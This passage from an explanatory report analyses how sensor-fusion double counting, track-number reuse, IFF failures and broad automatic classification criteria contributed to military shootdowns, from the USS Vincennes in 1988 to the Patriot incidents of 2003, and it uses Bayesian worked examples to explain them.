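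### Counting one report twice

The simplest fusion methods treat each matched report as independent evidence. This assumption can easily fail in a network, because a report may come back by another route without any record of its origin.

Suppose the prior odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 100. A ship's sensor then reports a feature that is 20 times more likely to appear on a hostile object than on any other. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 100, or a probability of 17 per cent. The ship sends its track to a headquarters, which passes it on over another network as a headquarters track. The ship receives it, mistakes it for independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by 20 again. The odds are now 400 to 100, or a probability of 80 per cent, although there has been only one observation. A third pass would raise the probability to almost 99 per cent.

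Engineers use the terms double counting, rumour propagation and data incest for the error of treating repeated information as independent evidence. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) puts the label "WRONG!" on the formula that multiplies neighbours' beliefs as though they were independent.

A similar problem affects position estimates. If software fuses an estimate that has a 100-metre error with a copy of that estimate, it calculates a new error of 71 metres. After ten such fusions the stated error is about 3 metres, even though there has been no new measurement. *State Estimation* (2026) follows one estimate as two agents pass it back and forth, and finds that both agents' stated error falls towards zero.

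A stated error that is too small also interferes with correlation. In the two-radar example, the gate allowed a gap of about 430 metres. If double counting reduces one radar's stated error almost to zero, the limit falls to about 300 metres. Some valid reports of the same aircraft then fail the test, which can create a duplicate track.

Software can prevent double counting entirely if it records where every piece of information came from. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes this as tracking the "pedigree" of each item that a unit sends or receives. One method, the channel filter, stores the information two units already share so that the software can remove it before fusing. The bookkeeping grows with the number of routes between units, and *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) notes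 that it is usually computationally heavy. It also works only if every unit in the chain preserves the record. If an older gateway strips out the original source, the next computer cannot check whether it has already counted the information.

A common alternative is covariance intersection, which needs no record of origin. It combines two estimates by a weighted average of their inverse covariances:

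P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Combining two copies of an estimate with a 100-metre error leaves the error at 100 metres, as it should. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014) recommends the method for large networks, where working out how the reports depend on one another is impractical.

Covariance intersection also discounts real confirmation. Combining two independent estimates with 100-metre errors should reduce the error to 71 metres, but covariance intersection leaves it at 100. The same approach to identity would keep the probability in the example at 17 per cent when the report came back, but would also keep it there when a second, independent sensor found the same feature and the probability should have risen to 80. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) recovers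 part of the loss by using several weights instead of one where some parts of the problem are known to be independent.

Too much caution seems the better error for avoiding friendly fire, because it leaves a track uncertain instead of confidently hostile. But the delay would endanger an air-defence crew facing a real attack, and wider stated error margins make it easier to merge a friendly unit's track with an enemy's.

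### Track numbers and the USS *Vincennes*

People usually refer to a track by its number, which can change. When software finds that two units have reported the same object, it keeps one track number and frees the other, which may later be assigned to a different object. An operator who still uses the old number to look up the first object will then get accurate data about the second.

This may have happened aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The victims were civilians, so this was not friendly fire. The case is useful because the ship's Aegis combat system recorded data second by second, so investigators could compare the computed picture with what the crew believed.

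According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The cruiser detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away and reported it over Link 11, an older naval data link, as track 4474. Its track number soon changed to 4131. The missiles struck barely seven minutes after the cruiser detected it.

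When the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away and climbing through 10,000 feet, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The display showed data for an aircraft 110 nautical miles to the south-east, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The timeline lists this without explanation. The investigators concluded that there had been no track crossover, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131.

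*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, records a different account by Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the *Vincennes*. The frigate USS *Sides* had also detected the airliner and reported it as 4131, a number outside its assigned block. The Aegis system correctly identified the two tracks as one object, adopted 4131 and released 4474, but it did not alert the operators. The destroyer USS *Spruance* then happened to give 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship brought that track into the network that the *Vincennes* was using. Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the A-6's speed and descent.

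Dotterway supports Rogers with a statistical comparison. In the ship's recorded data, the correlation between altitude and range is −0.997 without the five-second reading and −0.293 with it, so the reading clearly belongs to another aircraft, as its range and bearing already showed. The calculation cannot show that Rogers asked the question or that anyone answered it with the A-6's data. Both claims rest on his own account, and he had a personal interest in the explanation. The tapes could neither confirm nor refute his account because they did not preserve the actions at his console.

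The official finding is about the number 4131, so it does not refute his claim about 4474 either. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, presents the wrong-aircraft answer as fact, but the sources it names are the 1988 investigation and a later book.

A reused number would explain only part of what went wrong. The first report of falling altitude came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers ordered the missiles fired, and by then 4474 had probably left the system. Several crew members remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet around the time the missiles were fired, when it was at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing. It fell back through 7,800 feet only after the first missile hit. The Department of Defense investigators thought that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort what their displays showed.

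The evidence for another correlation error is stronger. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but his separate IFF set kept accepting replies from the area around the airfield. He saw a Mode II reply, which only military aircraft send, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. He matched it to the airliner and announced an F-14. The Aegis system attached only a Mode III reply, which civil aircraft also send, to the airliner's track, 4131, and showed the aircraft climbing throughout. The investigators recommended looking for a way to make the IFF set follow the selected track. USS *Gettysburg* had the reverse problem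 in 2024, when IFF returns failed to correlate with a track.

The crew of the *Sides* had the same aircraft on their radar and shared a track for it with the cruiser. Two of the crew took it for a civilian flight, and their commander judged that it was no threat. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had a better picture.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false F-14 report mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command noted that it had convinced key members of the air-defence team, who then did not change their minds. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it had made little difference. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Captain Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In his view, then, the rule that presumed an unidentified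 aircraft hostile mattered more than the mistaken match. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

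## Deciding friend or foe when no reply comes

Tracking software can establish where an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is. IFF systems query the object directly, but often receive no reply.

### Question and answer

An IFF interrogator on a ship, aircraft or missile battery transmits a coded question, and a transponder on the other object answers on a different frequency. RF Cafe, an electronics reference site, gives 1030 and 1090 megahertz as a popular pair. The reply's direction gives the object's bearing, and its delay gives the distance. DOT&E calls IFF a cooperative system because it can identify only objects that carry working equipment and the right codes.

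In the older Modes I, II and III, the crew set short codes by hand, and an enemy can set the same ones. Mode 4, which dates from the 1960s, is encrypted, so a transponder needs the current secret key to answer correctly. According to the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, the US programme office stopped generating Mode 4 keys in June 2020 and told all users to convert to Mode 5.

Mode 5 has stronger encryption, and Armada International, a defence magazine, reports that it changes its code every few seconds. Its replies can also include the country and number of the individual aircraft or ship. Two other changes bear directly on friendly fire. Replies from aircraft flying close together can overlap and become unreadable, so Mode 5 transponders wait a random interval before answering. The shooter also sends a last question, called a "lethal interrogation", just before firing. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA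 Mode 5 IFF*, from its 2014 annual report, explains that a Mode 5 transponder answers this question even when it is on standby.

The same report describes a trial off the US East Coast in June 2013, in which American and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties. Much of the equipment worked together, but Patriot and Aegis, the systems behind several of the best-known mistaken shootdowns, needed to make better use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis also missed the start of its part in the trial because the published start-up procedure for its interrogator was wrong. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16 because they used different versions of the message standard. One operator could therefore know that an aircraft was friendly while a missile crew elsewhere on the network did not. The services planned corrections, so these results show what can go wrong but not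 how the equipment performs today.

### What silence shows

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need both the equipment and the current key to fake one. It can still mislead if software or an operator attaches it to the wrong track. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because friendly aircraft and vehicles fail to reply for many innocent reasons:

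- They have no transponder, or have one that works only in a mode the shooter no longer uses.
- The crew have switched the transponder off. Asia Times notes that pilots sometimes do this to keep radio silence, since a reply could reveal them.
- The transponder is broken, or the crew have loaded the wrong key or set the wrong code.
- A hill or part of the aircraft itself blocks the line between the two antennas.
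- Jamming or an overlapping reply drowns out the answer.
- The shooter's interrogator is faulty.
- The reply arrives, but the software does not attach it to the track.

The lethal interrogation helps with a transponder on standby. It does nothing for one that is missing, broken or behind a mountain.

### How rare enemies change the odds

How strongly silence suggests an enemy depends on how many of the objects in view are enemies. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly objects for each enemy, a ratio from the record of the Patriot system in the 2003 Iraq war. If an illustrative 2 per cent of friendly objects fail to answer, there are 80 silent friends for each silent enemy. A crew that fired at every silent object would hit a friend about 99 times in 100.

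Now give the crew a classifier that flags enemies by their speed, height or radar signature. It catches 95 per cent of enemies and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of friends. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged object is an enemy:

P(enemy | alarm) = 0.95 × 1 ÷ (0.95 × 1 + 0.001 × 4,000) = 0.95 ÷ 4.95 ≈ 0.19

About 19 per cent of the alarms are enemies and the rest are friends, even though the classifier labels 99.9 per cent of all objects correctly. An alarm still raises the probability of an enemy from one in 4,001 to almost one in five, which justifies a closer look, but a crew that fired on every alarm would destroy about four friends for each enemy.

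The same classifier does far better where enemies are common:

| Friendly objects per enemy | Share of alarms that are enemies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 49% |
| 4,000 | 19% |

A system that performs well in an exercise with equal numbers on each side may therefore perform badly in a war where nearly every aircraft is friendly. Catching more enemies would hardly help. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy, only 20 per cent of alarms would be genuine even if the classifier caught every enemy. For 95 per cent of alarms to be genuine, it could wrongly flag no more than about one friend in 80,000.

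The relevant ratio is that of hostile to friendly objects among those similar to the one on the screen. An object approaching from enemy territory is more likely to be hostile than one that has just left a friendly airfield, and a crew can reasonably take this into account. But friendly aircraft also return from enemy territory, so a crew cannot tell from direction alone whether an object is hostile.

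Combining two kinds of evidence helps more. An industry source quoted in Asia Times says a pilot now needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before attacking. Suppose the crew in the example consider only objects that are both silent and flagged. If the two errors are independent, 2 per cent of the flagged friends are also silent, and 92 per cent of the objects they consider are enemies.

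The errors often have a common cause, though. A ridge that blocks a helicopter's IFF reply can also break up its radar track, which makes a false alarm more likely. If half of the friends flagged as enemies also fail to reply, only 32 per cent of the flagged objects that don't reply are enemies.

### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish civilians. The helicopters and the fighters belonged to the same coalition operation, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of 19, was supposed to control the air traffic there.

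The helicopters entered the no-fly zone at 9.21 a.m. and reported this by radio. The AWACS crew marked them as friendly on their displays. The crew could see that the helicopters were using the wrong Mode I code for the zone, but nobody told the pilots or moved them to the radio frequency that the fighters would use.

After a stop to collect passengers, the helicopters took off again at 9.54, and their friendly symbols returned to the AWACS displays. At 10.12 they flew into a mountainous area and disappeared from radar. A surveillance officer sent a flashing arrow to the senior director's screen to point this out, but the senior director did nothing, and the arrow disappeared automatically after a minute. At 10.21 another controller, who thought the helicopters had landed, got the senior director's permission to remove their symbols.

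One minute later, the lead F-15 pilot reported a low, slow aircraft 40 miles away. The controller replied "clear there", meaning that he had nothing on radar at that spot. The helicopters had by then been off radar for ten minutes, long enough to fly about 40 kilometres at their cruising speed of 130 knots. Their old symbols would not have marked their position accurately, but would have shown that two friendly helicopters were somewhere in those mountains.

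Both fighters then interrogated the contact. They got no valid reply in Mode I because of the wrong code. In Mode 4 they briefly got a friendly reply, then no valid reply. The Air Force's accident board never established why the equipment failed.

While the fighters closed in, the helicopters' IFF returns reappeared on the AWACS displays, and their friendly symbols reappeared on the senior director's screen. When the lead pilot reported the contact again at 10.25, the controller confirmed that he now had something at the same place. Nobody on the AWACS told the pilots that the contact might be friendly.

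The rules required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, 500 feet above them and 1,000 feet to one side. A fighter overtaking a helicopter at 320 knots gains 1,000 feet on it in less than two seconds. He reported two Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. Hinds have small wings for weapons, and the helicopters he saw were Black Hawks with large fuel tanks on either side, which nobody had told the pilots to expect. Both were dark green, unlike Iraq's tan Hinds, and had American flags on their doors, noses, bellies and fuel tanks. The second pilot flew past higher up and called "Tally 2". He later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters, but he did not tell the lead pilot that he couldn't confirm the type, and they fired at 10.30.

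The brief Mode 4 reply should have carried more weight than the later failures to get one. An Iraqi helicopter was very unlikely to produce a valid encrypted reply, while a friendly one in a deep valley could easily lose contact. The reply might have come from another friendly aircraft, but that possibility was also a reason to ask the AWACS.

The visual check was supposed to catch this kind of failure. It was probably less independent than it looked, because the pilots' expectations depended partly on the AWACS crew, who had not mentioned the helicopters. The day's flight orders listed Black Hawks as operating in the zone but gave no times or routes. "The Black Hawk did not even cross my mind," the lead pilot said later. The accident board blamed both pilots and the AWACS crew, and traced the events back to unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters. The board interviewed 137 witnesses,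 so the sequence of events is unusually well established, apart from the IFF fault.

### The B-1B strike in Zabul, 2014

Troops on the ground can also signal that they are friendly with infrared strobes, flashing lights invisible to the naked eye. On 9 June 2014, a US Air Force B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and one Afghan on a ridge in Zabul province, Afghanistan, after its crew looked for strobes and saw none. U.S. Central Command's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014) reconstructs the exchange almost minute by minute, although censors removed many names and details.

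A group of soldiers was waiting for helicopters in a valley that evening when insurgents opened fire. Staff Sergeant Jason McDonald sent a small team up a nearby hill to attack the insurgents from higher ground. The air controller, who directed the bomber by radio, was more than a kilometre away with the ground commander. A radio message about the team's move reached the command group, but nobody there effectively passed it on to the controller or the ground commander.

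At 7.54 p.m. the bomber's crew reported muzzle flashes on the ridge, about 150 metres from the friendly position. The flashes came from McDonald's team. The controller told the crew that only friendly troops had infrared strobes, so anyone else at that spot was an enemy. At 8 p.m. he asked whether the crew could see any strobes, and the officer operating the sensor answered "negative IR strobes".

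The officer could not have seen a strobe through the bomber's Sniper targeting pod, which could detect infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 micrometres. The strobes emitted light at 0.81 to 0.91 micrometres. At least one man on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet, and soldiers below saw it. One of the pilots was also searching with night-vision goggles, which can show strobes up to about 7 kilometres away. The bomber was flying a "five-mile orbit" roughly 12,000 feet above the ground. If five miles was the radius, the strobe was always beyond the goggles' range.

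*Deaths were avoidable in Afghan 'friendly fire' incident* (Millham, 2014) reports that the crew, the air controller and the ground commander all believed the pod could detect strobes. If they had started with even odds that the figures on the ridge were friendly, a negative result from a sensor that showed 95 per cent of strobes would have lowered the probability of friendly troops from 50 to about 5 per cent. But a sensor that could never show a strobe would give a negative result whoever was on the ridge, so the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent.

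Other checks also failed. In his formal attack message, the controller placed the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target, although their last reported position was about 140 metres south-east of it. When the crew asked him to confirm this, he repeated it and added that all the troops had their strobes on. The crew had drawn the positions on a card by hand instead of entering them in their digital map. Nobody in the aircraft mentioned that the friendly position had changed, or that the target was so close to the earlier one.

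The bomber needed four passes and about 21 minutes to release its two bombs, which left time to discover the mistake. During that time McDonald took the strobe off his helmet, left it on a pack to mark the position in the valley, and climbed the ridge to join his men, where he died with them. A few minutes after the impact, when some already feared that the bombs had hit friendly troops, the controller asked whether the sensor could pick up strobes, and the crew again said that it could.

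U.S. Central Command concluded that better communication and standard procedures would have prevented the deaths. The television programme *60 Minutes* later asked whether the equipment was the real cause. In *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018), crews replied that the limitation was in the Sniper pod and was not unique to the B-1. Air Force Times (2014) lists the F-15E, several versions of the F-16 and the A-10 among the other aircraft that carried the pod.

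The two explanations are compatible. The pod's limitation would have done little harm if the crew had known about it. The controller would then have needed another way to find out who was on the ridge, but the false belief gave him a reason to stop looking.

### The opposite error: Tower 22, 2024

Holding fire on unidentified objects is also dangerous, because some of them are enemies. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported a preliminary explanation from two anonymous officials that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time. The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* then reported a newer assessment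 that seemed to contradict this.

The Army's later investigation fits neither account well. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a heavily censored copy of the report. An unknown object appeared on the operations centre's screen at about 5.31 a.m., so the radar had detected something. The watch team and their surveillance camera were following the American drone as it landed. The explosion came four minutes later. Team members told investigators they had seen two objects, which they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess" the object.

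The friendly drone therefore seems to have distracted the team, and the newspaper's account gives no sign that anyone mistook the attacking drone for the friendly one. The attackers may have timed the strike for the landing, when the base had a limited view of what was approaching. The investigators also blamed exhaustion, inadequate drills and confusion about who could make decisions. More than half the report remains secret, so this reading could change.

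The first accounts were also wrong to imply that the defenders could have shot the drone down if they had recognised it. The base had only electronic systems for disabling or diverting drones. Four months earlier, Army Central, the command above it, had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down. Army Central also refused a request for a radar better at detecting drones. But the watch team had about four minutes in which they could have ordered everyone to take cover.

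### Why small drones are hard to identify

A small drone is hard to tell from a large bird on radar because both reflect little radar energy and fly low and slowly. Tower 22's radars did not classify what they detected, so the watch team had to judge whether an object was a drone.

Even a clear picture of a drone may not show whose it is, because both sides in a war can buy the same commercial models or build similar ones from the same parts. There is also little time to look. A drone first seen 2 kilometres away and flying at 40 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds.

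A transponder would solve part of the problem, and large drones can carry one. *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, from DE&S, the British defence ministry's equipment arm, includes the Watchkeeper reconnaissance drone among the platforms with Mode 5 trials under way or complete. The British programme cost £260 million for just over 400 aircraft, ships, vehicles and radars, or roughly £650,000 each, far more than a small drone is worth. Collins Aerospace has advertised a drone transponder that is 66 per cent smaller and lighter than the standard one, but even that may be too heavy for a drone that a soldier carries in a backpack. A transponder also needs secret keys, which an enemy might recover from a crashed drone.

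If most friendly drones have no transponder, a drone's failure to reply is very weak evidence that it is an enemy. Suppose there are equal numbers of friendly and enemy drones, and one in ten friendly drones replies when queried but no enemy drone does. The probability that a silent drone is an enemy is then 53 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the query.

In January 2026, NATO's procurement agency signed a three-year framework agreement with the Turkish company ASELSAN for IFF interrogators that work with shoulder-fired air-defence missiles. According to Army Recognition's *NATO Awards ASELSAN Contract to Add Friend-or-Foe Identification to Shoulder-Fired Air Defenses* (2026), the purchase is a response to airspace crowded with drones and friendly aircraft. The interrogators should help a soldier avoid shooting down a friendly helicopter, because the helicopter can reply, but they cannot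 tell a friendly drone without a transponder from an enemy one. The purchase is also not evidence of how well they will work in combat.

Forces can also identify small drones without querying them. A drone's control station usually tracks the drone's position and can send it to the shared picture unless jamming cuts the link. Commanders can reserve certain routes and times for friendly drones. Both methods depend on the right information reaching every unit that might shoot, and an enemy who learns a reserved route can use it too.

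## Automatic classification: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A missing IFF reply does the most harm when software treats it as a sign that an aircraft is hostile, as the US Army's Patriot air-defence system did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, and an American fighter fired on another Patriot battery.

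Patriot's task in that war was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. In both shootdowns, the crews believed they were firing at a missile.

### How Patriot labelled and engaged a track

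A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. A battalion headquarters, under the operational control of the Air Force, coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software compares its speed, altitude and flight path with stored criteria, takes account of any IFF reply, and labels the track as an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew see the label as a symbol on their screen.

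A ballistic missile follows a fairly distinctive path. After its engine burns out, it falls along a curve, and software can calculate roughly where it will land. An anti-radiation missile is harder to tell from an aircraft because both can fly level, descend and turn.

The real criteria are not public, but an invented rule shows how broad criteria can misclassify a friendly jet. Suppose the software labels an object an anti-radiation missile if it doesn't answer IFF, is descending almost straight towards the radar, and is flying at between 200 and 1,200 metres per second. The speed band is wide so that it covers missiles from many countries. A friendly jet with a broken transponder, descending at 230 metres per second towards an airfield behind the radar, meets every condition. If the enemy's only such missile flies at 600 to 900 metres per second, a band set for that missile would exclude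 the jet.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the system then goes from classifying an object to firing at it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

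Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s designed to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistaken labels are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for people to carry out each step. Hawley thinks the experience left the Army with unwarranted trust in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He also criticises the mode for having few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without stopping it.

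### The RAF Tornado, 23 March

Sources date the loss of the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 to either 22 or 23 March, and both dates are right. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives the time as 2348 Greenwich Mean Time on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

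The crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and a change in any one of several of them would probably have prevented the attack.

The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles contributed to the shootdown. They were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms.

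The Tornado's IFF also failed. The ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator later checked the switches at the right times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It judged the most likely cause to be a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. A Mode 4 reply would have kept the aircraft from being classified as a missile and attacked.

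The inquiry also criticised the battery for not having the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working. The missing codes would have mattered if the Tornado's fault had affected only Mode 4. But if the transponder had lost power, as the inquiry thought most likely, it presumably could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links, so they lacked the wider air picture. The inquiry suspected that the limited communications also explained their trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. It considered that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

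That is plausible, because others could have followed the Tornado on its way back from Iraq. But the wider picture could have helped only if it showed the aircraft as friendly and the crew compared it with their own screen within the minute. The Defense Science Board doubted that connected units had such a picture. It found that the links, and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, were "simply not there". The missing equipment would have improved the crew's chances of identifying the aircraft correctly, but would not have guaranteed it. CNA (2017), a US defence research organisation, describes the broader problem as a persistent failure of US systems to work together, which increases the risk of friendly fire.

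Information also failed to reach the planners. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but those procedures didn't account for where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. A separate procedure existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The American investigation shared information with the British one but reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains more, because the failed transponder left the Tornado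 unidentified but would not have led the system to classify it as a missile without the broad criteria.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, 24 March

The day after a Patriot crew mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, an American F-16 attacked another Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that, according to Central Command, the battery's radar had locked onto the jet, meaning it was tracking the aircraft closely enough to guide a missile. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

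The attack took place on Monday 24 March. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, dates it to 25 March, the day Central Command announced it.

In this case, a pilot misidentified the Patriot radar and fired on it. The Defense Science Board says only that the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Nobody has published what label Patriot gave the F-16 or whether the battery queried its transponder, so the case provides little evidence about either the classification criteria or IFF.

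It is also unclear whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic, but it gives no source, so the account remains anecdotal. If it is true, the pilot may have narrowly escaped an unattended battery.

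A radar lock did not prove that a launch was imminent. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that Patriot radars had locked onto more than a few allied aircraft. The aircrews dropped chaff to confuse the radar, manoeuvred hard and called AWACS radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

The clearest failure here was in data sharing. The Army must have known roughly where its battery was, but the pilot apparently didn't know that the radar he had detected belonged to it. A cockpit display of friendly batteries would have let him compare their positions with the radar's before he fired.

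### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Patriot missiles hit one of them and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence in that summary. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, and its crew concluded that it was heading for them and the troops they were defending. The reports made the operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that they had correctly detected the same hostile missile.

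Unlike in the Tornado case, the battery that fired received data from other units. This data made matters worse because it was wrong and each site treated the others' reports as confirmation.

The second radar's confirmation was probably weaker than it looked. Central Command's summary does not explain what misled the operators, but Hawley writes that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. According to Ding, when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile paths, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second radar may have helped create the false track it seemed to confirm.

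Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will show one at the same time on only one occasion in a million, so agreement between them is strong evidence that the missile is real. But if interference between the radars causes both errors, one radar will show a false missile nearly every time the other does, and the chance of false agreement stays close to one in 1,000.

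Hawley's account also differs on what was labelled a missile. Central Command's summary implies that the operators mistook the aircraft itself for one. Hawley believes they fired at a missile that did not exist, without knowing for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. He writes that the interceptor looked for the missile and found the F/A-18. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the aircraft could have caused the ghost track without itself being labelled a missile. If Hawley is right, better IFF might not have prevented the attack. The F/A-18 could have answered correctly while the ghost track beside it remained hostile because nothing was there to reply.

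As a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which was meant to give people time to check again. On 2 April, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the battery to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

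The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The wording of Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is closer to Hawley's account. According to the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two interceptors were then launched. The summary adds that the operators violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but does not explain how. Hawley's account is the only source for the intentions he attributes to the director.

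Navy officials told White's father that his son saw the two launches through his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, which hit in less than ten seconds. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The failures in the three cases were different:

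| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria made a descending aircraft an anti-radiation missile | Pilot took a friendly radar for an enemy one; Patriot's label for the jet unknown | False ballistic missile track, probably from radar interference |
| IFF | Aircraft's transponder failed; battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Role unknown | Role unknown; no use against a track with no object behind it |
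| Communications | Battery had no direct link to headquarters | Role unknown | Links worked, but an order to prepare caused a launch |
| Shared track data | Crew lacked the wider air picture | Pilot apparently did not know whose radar it was | Several sites reinforced the same error |

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

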